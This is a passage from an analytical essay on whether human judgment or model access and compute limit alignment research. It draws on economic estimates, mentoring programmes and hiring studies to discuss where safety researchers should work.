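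Forethought has an argument against the second version. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments anyone can run has fallen over the past decade, yet algorithms kept improving. But in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five researchers from leading AI companies considered a hypothetical 900-fold increase in cognitive labour. The main conclusion was that compute for experiments would probably be a bottleneck.

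The data are too weak to decide between the two versions:

- Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This means they assumed that the number of frontier experiments, the input they wanted to study, never changed.
- The second version has training compute on both sides of the equation, so its close fit to the data is not very reassuring.
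- The staff numbers include operations and product staff as well as researchers, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.
- When Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated compute prices, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the robustness results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of 1.

The assumption about research compute looks especially doubtful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The assumption and this estimate may define research compute differently. A wrong ratio also doesn't matter if it stays constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it stayed constant. Cunningham and colleagues call the Whitfill and Wu findings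 inconclusive.

Company budgets give a rougher estimate of how much each input matters. If a company minimises its costs, the share of its budget that goes on an input equals the percentage by which output rises when it buys 1% more of that input. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of training models went on researchers' salaries. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) uses a matching compute share of about two-thirds. If the elasticity of substitution between staff and compute is 1, those shares imply that doubling staff would raise output by 26% and doubling compute would raise it by 59%. But a budget share reflects only what the company believes about its inputs, and one year's shares aren't enough to estimate how easily one input replaces the other.

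Cunningham and colleagues focus on how much more research a better model produces, because they want to know when AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or chips. In their calibration, 15% more research effort makes algorithms about 15% more efficient, which adds about one point to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The acceleration therefore sustains itself if each additional point raises research effort by at least 15%.

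Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure has been about 9%. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and Claude's score had risen by 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a compounded gain of about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). The researchers think the engineers probably overestimated their gains, and METR (2026) describes the calibration as "very loose" in a July note on the paper.

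In early 2026, open-weight models were on average eight points behind the frontier. If the 9% did apply to alignment research, a researcher whose agents were that far behind would be about half as productive as one with the best agents. This would affect groups that have to rely on open-weight agents, and perhaps everyone outside a company that keeps its best model to itself. But most outsiders can rent a model much closer to the frontier than that.

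### Why none of this measures alignment research

All of these estimates concern making models more capable. Cunningham and colleagues measure output as algorithmic efficiency, or how little training compute it takes to reach a given level of ability. Alignment research has no similar unit. A count of repaired faults, for example, would leave out a study showing that everyone had been testing for the wrong fault.

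The labour measured in these studies isn't a measure of judgment either. Whitfill and Wu treat every employee as identical, so a person who spots a false assumption behind ten studies counts the same as someone who runs one of them. Cunningham and colleagues mention a "lack of taste" as one reason human labour might become a bottleneck, but leave modelling taste to future work.

Estimating an elasticity from prices would be hard even with perfect records. An alignment team inside a company is usually given compute by a manager rather than buying it on a market. An outside group can't buy a frontier checkpoint at any price, so there is no price change for it to respond to.

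It isn't clear in which direction alignment research would differ from capabilities research. Many outside projects use small models and need little compute, which suggests a lower weight on K. Experiments also settle fewer of the important questions in alignment, so more compute is probably a worse substitute for judgment than in capabilities research.

The experiments on automated alignment research provide only a little local evidence. The August finding was that human starting ideas made no difference to agents' results, but this doesn't show what one more person would add by helping to choose the fault or design the tests.

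### What the formula leaves out

H and K are separate in the formula, but agents can supply judgment themselves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many complementary tasks, some of which only humans can do. In this model, better technology lets each unit of compute do more research and also shrinks the share of human-only tasks.

In the 100-day project, making the agents a hundred times faster than people instead of ten would raise the speed-up from 3.6 to 4.8. If the agents stayed ten times faster but also did half of the judgment work, the speed-up would be 5.3, and its upper limit would rise from five to ten. A modest improvement in agents' judgment can therefore speed up a project more than a large improvement in their speed, provided that their judgment is as good as the human judgment it replaces.

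Agents that supply judgment also use chips that could have run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues report OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. K therefore includes at least two inputs, compute for agents and compute for experiments, and a laboratory can shift chips from one to the other.

Bad judgment creates a more serious problem, because a flawed safety result that people believe can do harm. The CES formula leaves this out, since more compute never reduces output in it. Say that a sound result is worth 1 and a flawed one that gets through review is worth −3, because it makes a developer overconfident. If 80% of accepted results are sound, 100 results are worth 80 − 60 = 20. If 70% are sound, they are worth 70 − 90 = −20. If a laboratory uses ten times the compute to produce 1,000 results, these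 totals become 200 and −200. With these made-up values, more compute is harmful if fewer than three-quarters of the accepted results are sound.

Model access is also less divisible than compute, since a group either has a model's weights or doesn't. For a group with one unit of judgment and no K, the formula gives an output of 0.25 at an elasticity of 2 and zero at an elasticity of 0.5. A study of when a fault appeared in a particular training run fits the lower elasticity, because insight can't replace the checkpoints. A theoretical argument about what to measure is closer to the higher one.

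A single elasticity for the whole field can therefore hide what happens in individual projects. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) shows this for companies that use AI. In its model, each company needs people who check AI output and other labour in fixed proportions, so it can't replace the checkers with other labour. Together, the companies still behave like a CES economy in which one kind of labour can replace the other. Similarly, funders might see alignment research shift smoothly from judgment to compute because projects that need little review have become more common, even if no project has managed to replace its reviewers.

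### Observations that would separate the cases

Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, though they note that this would be expensive. Varying AI labour instead of human labour would be cheaper. It would be cheaper still to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

If doubling both inputs doubles output, the managers' answers could be checked against the formula by multiplying the gains from doubling each input alone. A product below 2 means the inputs are complements, and a product above 2 means they are substitutes. A manager who expects 1.33 times the output from doubling either input is describing complements, because 1.33 × 1.33 is about 1.8. A manager who expects 1.46 times is describing substitutes, because the product is about 2.1. These estimates are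 close enough that managers' guesses might not distinguish the two cases. Managers can decide what to add today by choosing the input with the larger gain, but they need the elasticity to predict whether that choice will still be right when compute is ten times cheaper.

For alignment research, the survey would have to ask about each stage separately and replace "researchers" with people who can do a specific job, such as designing a test or finding a flaw in a finished study. A trial could give some teams an extra month of an experienced evaluator's time and others an extra month of GPU time. Outside judges would then assess the results without knowing what each team had received. They would have to count false conclusions as well as useful ones to detect harmful output.

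Comparing what people and agents achieve for the same money would also help. The Decoder describes METR's study of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed roughly 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour, and spent most of that time on ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on an already highly optimised record, and they made only small contributions. A similar study of a known alignment fault could show when an extra dollar achieves more if spent on people than on agents.

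Such comparisons depend heavily on the starting point. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples by taking the low-hanging ones. If agents do very well on a fault that nobody has tried to repair, they may only have found the easy improvements. To show that they can replace experienced researchers, they would have to keep finding improvements after the easy ones had run out.

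Researchers could also study past events, such as the 18-day suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026. They could check the logs of groups that had been using it as a research agent. If those groups completed about as many experiments as before and drew equally sound conclusions, access to the newest model was not what limited them. But the suspension was short, and many groups could switch to models nearly as good, so only a large drop would tell researchers much about the value of the strongest agents.

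## What this means for where safety researchers work

Knowing whether judgment or model access limits alignment research would not settle where researchers should live. If judgment is scarce, an expert in Nairobi or Melbourne is worth funding only if they can exercise that judgment from there, can see the work that needs judging, and have someone who will act on their conclusions. Moving to San Francisco helps with scarce access only if living there gives researchers access.

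### What living near a developer provides

Living near a developer mostly doesn't give researchers access. METR's evaluators can read Anthropic's internal documents because of a contract, which a researcher living nearby would also need. Citizenship and country can matter too, as the June ban and the dispute over Britain's access showed. Even a job at a developer may not bring much access. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that some employees say they have little more access than academics do.

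Living nearby has a larger effect on who gets hired. Alex Altair, who recently recruited for a small research team, told Transformer that he has to vet strangers and that people he already knows are much easier to take on. MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, similarly found in 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 that having worked with a candidate, or hearing a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague, counted for more than credentials, interviews or even publications. MATS attributes this to a shortage of senior people, because an organisation that can supervise only a few juniors can't risk hiring the wrong ones. Someone who lives in a hub is more likely to meet the people whose endorsements count, and may then get model access through the job.

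Safety jobs used to cluster in San Francisco and London. *Alignment-related jobs outside of London/SF* reports that, around 2023, the two cities had 77 of the 112 safety and policy roles on one job board. That count is too old to describe the current market. *Research Scientist*, a job listing from FAR.AI, a non-profit with offices in Berkeley, is open to remote workers in most countries if they overlap with the Berkeley working day for two hours.

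Hiring procedures can also favour people nearby. One candidate interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* said that multi-day in-person work tests create problems with travel, visas and existing jobs for people who live elsewhere. The article draws on 25 new interviews, 18 of them with experienced professionals trying to enter the field. Most of these 18 were found through outreach from an earlier article on the same subject, so people with a bad experience may be overrepresented. Many of them worked in fields such as policy, law and operations.

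### How researchers acquire taste

In *Research Taste Exercises*, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah (2021) argues that research taste develops slowly because researchers get too little feedback. Testing an idea often takes months, so a researcher learns only a few times a year whether a choice was good. Most of his exercises provide quicker but less reliable feedback. In one, a researcher lists ideas, asks a respected mentor to rate each from 1 to 10, and discusses the ones they disagree about. In another, the researcher waits for others to try the same idea and compares the outcome with the result the researcher expected.

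A rough calculation shows how much the quick feedback might be worth. If a verdict on whether an idea is good is right with probability p, and good and bad ideas are equally common, it carries this much information:

bits = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Suppose a mentor is right 62% of the time, the accuracy that the TASTE raters' first readings would imply if their errors were independent. Suppose also that a finished project gives the right answer 95% of the time. Each rating then carries 0.04 bits of information and each project 0.71, so about 17 ratings carry as much information as one project. A mentor could give that many in an afternoon. But this comparison assumes that the mentor's errors are unrelated. A mentor who always overrates one kind of project will also teach that preference.

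None of this requires a shared office. A mentor can rate a list by email, and the discussions that made TASTE's most confident ratings more consistent could presumably have happened on a video call. Research intimacy, Olah's term for the familiarity that comes from working on a problem directly, is harder to get remotely. He recommends getting it by helping with someone else's project. He presents these ideas as a rough note based on his own experience.

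Agents make some of that hands-on experience available anywhere. With half-hour training runs on one rented chip, a researcher can predict the results of twenty experiments in a week and check every prediction. This should improve the researcher's sense of which methods work. It helps much less with choosing problems, where feedback still takes months or years.

The judgments that agents leave to people may also be fairly easy to make remotely. Two participants in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) thought that AI systems could easily produce many ideas, but that telling the good ones from the bad would be harder. Another argued that most ideas are mediocre and a few are very valuable. If agents generate the ideas, a researcher in another country can choose among them. Many other participants thought that AI lacked creativity, which may depend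 more on chance conversations than choosing among ideas does.

Taste probably goes out of date as well. Researchers learn rules of thumb from particular models, and someone who saw a technique fail on small models may wrongly reject it for large ones. The ability to tell whether a conclusion follows from its data should last much longer. Nobody seems to have measured how fast either declines. Researchers could ask experts to judge recent ideas with known outcomes, as Wen, Si and colleagues did, and compare people who use current models every day with people who stopped a year ago. Distance alone shouldn't make taste much more outdated, since researchers in most places can rent the released models, except when judging behaviour that has so far appeared only inside a company.

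### Mentoring at a distance

Remote mentoring has grown quickly. SPAR, which pairs aspiring researchers with experienced mentors for three months, offered more than 80 projects in autumn 2025, nearly double the previous round, and expected to accept over 200 mentees. It offered more than 130 projects for spring 2026, all part-time and remote.

It is hard to tell how well this works. Topaz, rebecca_baron and Covarrubias report in *Register for SPAR Demo Day on Saturday, Dec 13* (2025) that conferences such as ICML and NeurIPS have accepted SPAR projects and that some mentees have received full-time job offers. These examples come from the organisers and don't show how often projects or mentees succeed. MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni, out of 446 fellows over four years, work in AI safety or security. But Transformer describes MATS as nearly as hard to get into as Harvard, so many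 of those fellows would probably have found such work anyway. MATS says in its job advertisement *Impact Analyst* (2026) that its understanding of its impact is "more qualitative than it should be".

These figures also don't separate remote workers from office workers. MATS may have the data to do so. Fellows in its summer 2026 programme would work in Berkeley, in London or remotely "depending on mentor preference". Because mentors' preferences decide the location, comparing remote and in-person fellows would be more informative than usual, though mentors who prefer remote work may differ in other ways. There may also be too few remote fellows to compare, since MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* describes the twelve weeks as taking place at its two offices.

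A survey of 37 people in Australia and New Zealand suggests what researchers far from the hubs lack. In *2/3 Aussie and NZ AI safety folk often or sometimes feel*, respondents rated how much various barriers held them back, from 0 to 5. The 21 in technical work gave these scores:

| Barrier | Average score |
|---|---|
| Lack of mentorship | 3.3 |
| Lack of local, well-paying jobs | 2.8 |
| Lack of good feedback on their work | 2.5 |
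| Lack of local networks | 2.2 |
| Lack of collaborators | 2.1 |

Olah's account would predict the respondents' complaints about mentorship and feedback. But the survey had no comparison group in London or Berkeley, where junior researchers might complain about mentorship just as much. More than half of the respondents had not yet found a job in the field, and the survey may predate the recent growth of remote programmes.

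If the field has too few mentors, remote programmes mainly change who gets mentored. They add mentors only when they bring in senior people who could not otherwise mentor anyone, such as a professor in a city with no safety organisation. They can also solve part of the hiring problem, because a mentor who has worked with someone for three months can write a reference employers trust. MATS suggests that every fellow should leave with a structured evaluation of taste, speed, communication and independence. Some of the organisations it interviewed warned that three months is often too short to tell independent researchers from people who do well under close supervision.

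### Independent errors and shared training

Distance could also be an advantage, because experts who make different mistakes can correct one another. How much this helps depends on how different their mistakes are.

Suppose a panel votes on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a proposal is worth funding, and each member is right 62% of the time. In the first case, the members' errors are independent. In the second, all members come from one community with a blind spot that covers 20% of questions. They are right 30% of the time on those questions and 70% of the time on the rest, which averages 62%. In the third, the panel draws equally on three communities of the same quality whose blind spots don't overlap.

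| Panel size | One community | Three communities | Fully independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| 9 | 74% | 77% | 77% |
| 27 | 79% | 86% | 90% |
| 99 | 80% | 96% | 99% |

A panel from one community never does better than 80%, however many people join it, because it usually gets the blind-spot questions wrong. The same limit applies whether its members share an office or live in 99 countries. The mix of communities matters much less for small panels, so a journal that uses three reviewers per paper shouldn't expect a large benefit from it.

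Safety researchers seem closer to a single community than to full independence. Olah warns researchers that their collaborators and advisers probably influence their taste heavily, and asks them to state the best case for a neighbouring school of research. An article in Transformer describes a field in which many researchers share funders, workplaces and friends in a few cities. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that is also Transformer's main funder, has alone put more than $205 million into groups working on advanced AI since January 2024. The article also quotes a group of researchers who worry about groupthink because studies of scheming come mostly from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected very powerful AI soon.

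Remote programmes can spread these biases as well as skill. A mentee in São Paulo who learns from a mentor in Berkeley gets feedback they previously lacked because of distance, and probably picks up some of the mentor's blind spots too. A person's training is therefore a better guide to their independence than where they live. Someone with fifteen years in medical statistics might add more to a panel than another graduate of the same fellowship, even if the statistician lives in Berkeley.

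Newcomers who don't know AI safety will make mistakes that insiders would avoid, but researchers in established fields also know things that safety researchers have missed. Researchers in natural language processing complain to Transformer that newcomers to interpretability keep reinventing existing methods. Hiring may screen out the people who could have told them those methods exist. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, five of the interviewees on the hiring side described questions about values, such as which events a candidate had attended, that tested familiarity with the community more than professional competence.

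### Funding senior judgment

Africa thinks the field should stop funding implementation capacity and invest heavily in researchers with good taste and in the infrastructure that lets them use it. He divides research into four categories:

- A is specified technical execution, such as running a standard set of tests on a new model.
- B is open-ended work in a known area, such as designing a new test for sycophancy.
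- C is formalisation, such as defining deceptive alignment precisely.
- D is conceptual and strategic judgment, such as deciding what the whole field should work on.

In March 2026 he expected AI to take over nearly all category A alignment work within 6 to 12 months. He wants grantmakers and universities to fund categories B and C but not A, and his own team to focus on C and D while building tools to automate A.

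If he is right, a senior researcher far from the hubs no longer needs a local team of programmers. MATS heard similarly that experienced engineers get much more from AI coding tools than juniors do, because they notice badly designed code that juniors often accept. The organisations MATS interviewed expect demand for junior technical work to fall over two to five years, which is slower than Africa's forecast. At the time of the interviews, they still strongly preferred people who could quickly run experiments on an existing agenda.

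The advice is difficult to follow because funders must first identify who has good taste. A recruiter interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* had to screen candidates for taste without any shared definition of it. Funders may fall back on reputation and personal acquaintance, which would keep the money in the hubs. A fairer test would ask candidates to forecast the results of experiments already under way, then check their forecasts against the results.

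Cutting junior work could also reduce the later supply of senior researchers, if people acquire research taste by helping on other people's projects, as Olah recommends. Funders can avoid this by paying for junior projects as training, even where an agent would do the work more cheaply. Africa has low confidence in his advice to hire many high-taste people, and he reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, described both taste and smart executors as bottlenecks.

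### Whether anyone can act on good judgment

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, argues that the main limits on alignment research are structural barriers that neither smarter people nor smarter models would remove. It criticises what it calls the "big" version of the case for automated alignment research, which holds that model capability limits research, so safety research will speed up along with the risks. Some forecasters have inferred from this that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. The paper replies that useful progress depends on building institutional capacity.

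Slow hiring may be one such barrier. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes a senior professional who went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. At that pace, an organisation that began hiring at the start of a six-month critical period would still be interviewing when it ended. An agent can run thousands of experiments in that time, but it can't sign an access agreement or make a developer delay a release.

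*When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026), a study of groups of AI agents, provides some experimental support. A group could have enough intelligence and information and still fail to act on what its members knew. Better rules helped more than smarter agents when the rules fixed a structural problem that ability alone couldn't. But rules often made no difference. Penalties had no effect when nobody could observe violations, and capable models sometimes made an institutional procedure unnecessary. Many of the settings were artificial, and groups of agents may behave differently from companies or governments.

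The argument about institutions is stronger for safety assessments than for research methods. A better way to reduce sycophancy can spread because other researchers download it and find that it works, but a warning that a model is unsafe has no effect unless someone with authority over its release takes it seriously. The need for institutional capacity therefore weakens the simple case for dispersed experts. It isn't a reason to prefer hubs in themselves, since a well-connected institute in Nairobi could have more influence than an unaffiliated expert in San Francisco.

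### Four researchers outside the hubs

Theorists lose the least access, because definitions, proofs and most of the earlier work are public, as is the work that needs judging. Africa tentatively expected AI to automate well-specified theory 6 to 12 months later than experimental machine learning, based partly on a comparison of coding benchmarks with FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. At the time, the best model solved 37.5% of the hardest problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported that by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of that set. Skill at finding proofs may therefore not stay scarce for long. Deciding whether a definition captures the right concern looks safer from automation, because there is still no easy way to check the answer.

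The theorist loses the chance to talk with people who know how models are actually trained, and may therefore spend a year on an elegant definition that nobody can use. Regular calls with an experimental researcher would make up for much of this loss, as would having agents test each definition on a small open-weight model. Visiting for a few weeks each year might make up for the rest.

A benchmark designer can influence frontier research without anyone's permission. Chen and colleagues used public benchmarks, so the people who wrote those benchmarks shaped the research regardless of where they lived. But the designer gives up seeing new failures early.

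Distance also makes it harder to keep a test useful. Chen and colleagues note that benchmarks need new curation for each model as the tasks become easier. If a model scores 0.6 on a test and each new release halves the gap to a perfect score of 1, the scores rise to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, and after three releases the test is too easy under the rule these researchers used. The designer therefore needs steady funding to run new models and replace old items. A one-off grant would pay for a benchmark that is out of date within a year or so. Quick access to transcripts of new failures would remove most of the remaining disadvantage of distance.

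Reviewers of safety assessments have more to gain from working outside the developer, and also more to lose. Someone with a different employer and different training may notice an assumption that the developer's staff all share, as in the earlier example of correlated evidence. Such reviewers may also still be needed after much of the research is automated. *Automation collapse* argues that if people validate automated alignment research through testing, humans will still have to do the safety assurance, much as they would for human-written methods.

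But a good reviewer can change a decision only by seeing the relevant evidence, spotting the flaw and persuading the developer to act. Say the chances are 30%, 50% and 20%:

0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 3%

Perfect judgment would raise this only to 6%. If the reviewer could see 90% of the evidence, ordinary judgment would give 9%. If the developer also acted on 60% of valid criticisms, the figure would rise to 27%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how little extra skill helps a reviewer who can't see the evidence and whose criticisms the developer can ignore.

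A contract could fix both problems without the reviewer moving, since METR has already evaluated an OpenAI model remotely. The contract would need to give the reviewer the right to disclose redactions, as METR has at Anthropic, and require the developer to reply in writing before release. For ordinary papers, a planned journal might help by giving a distant expert's verdict some weight. The proposal for it, *An Alignment Journal*, describes peer review in the field as fragmented and short of suitable reviewers. However, the journal would have no authority over a confidential risk report.

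Post-training engineers, who turn a raw model into a well-behaved product, lose the most by working outside a frontier company. MATS distinguishes research at these companies from production work, where a change has to reduce harmful output without damaging coding, accuracy or the ability to follow instructions, and concludes that production work can't be studied anywhere else. An outsider can practise many of the techniques on an open-weight model, but can't find out how a fix interacts with the rest of a developer's training system.

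Moving to San Francisco would not by itself restore that access. The companies fill many of these jobs with engineers they already employ, who know the systems, and a safety fellowship does little to help an outsider compete. MATS recommends giving fellows shared computing clusters and large codebases where they can practise working as a production team does. An organisation could provide these remotely, and they would prepare an engineer for the job, but only the developer can supply the production system. Whether the engineer then has to move depends on the employer's security rules, so it makes sense to get the job first.
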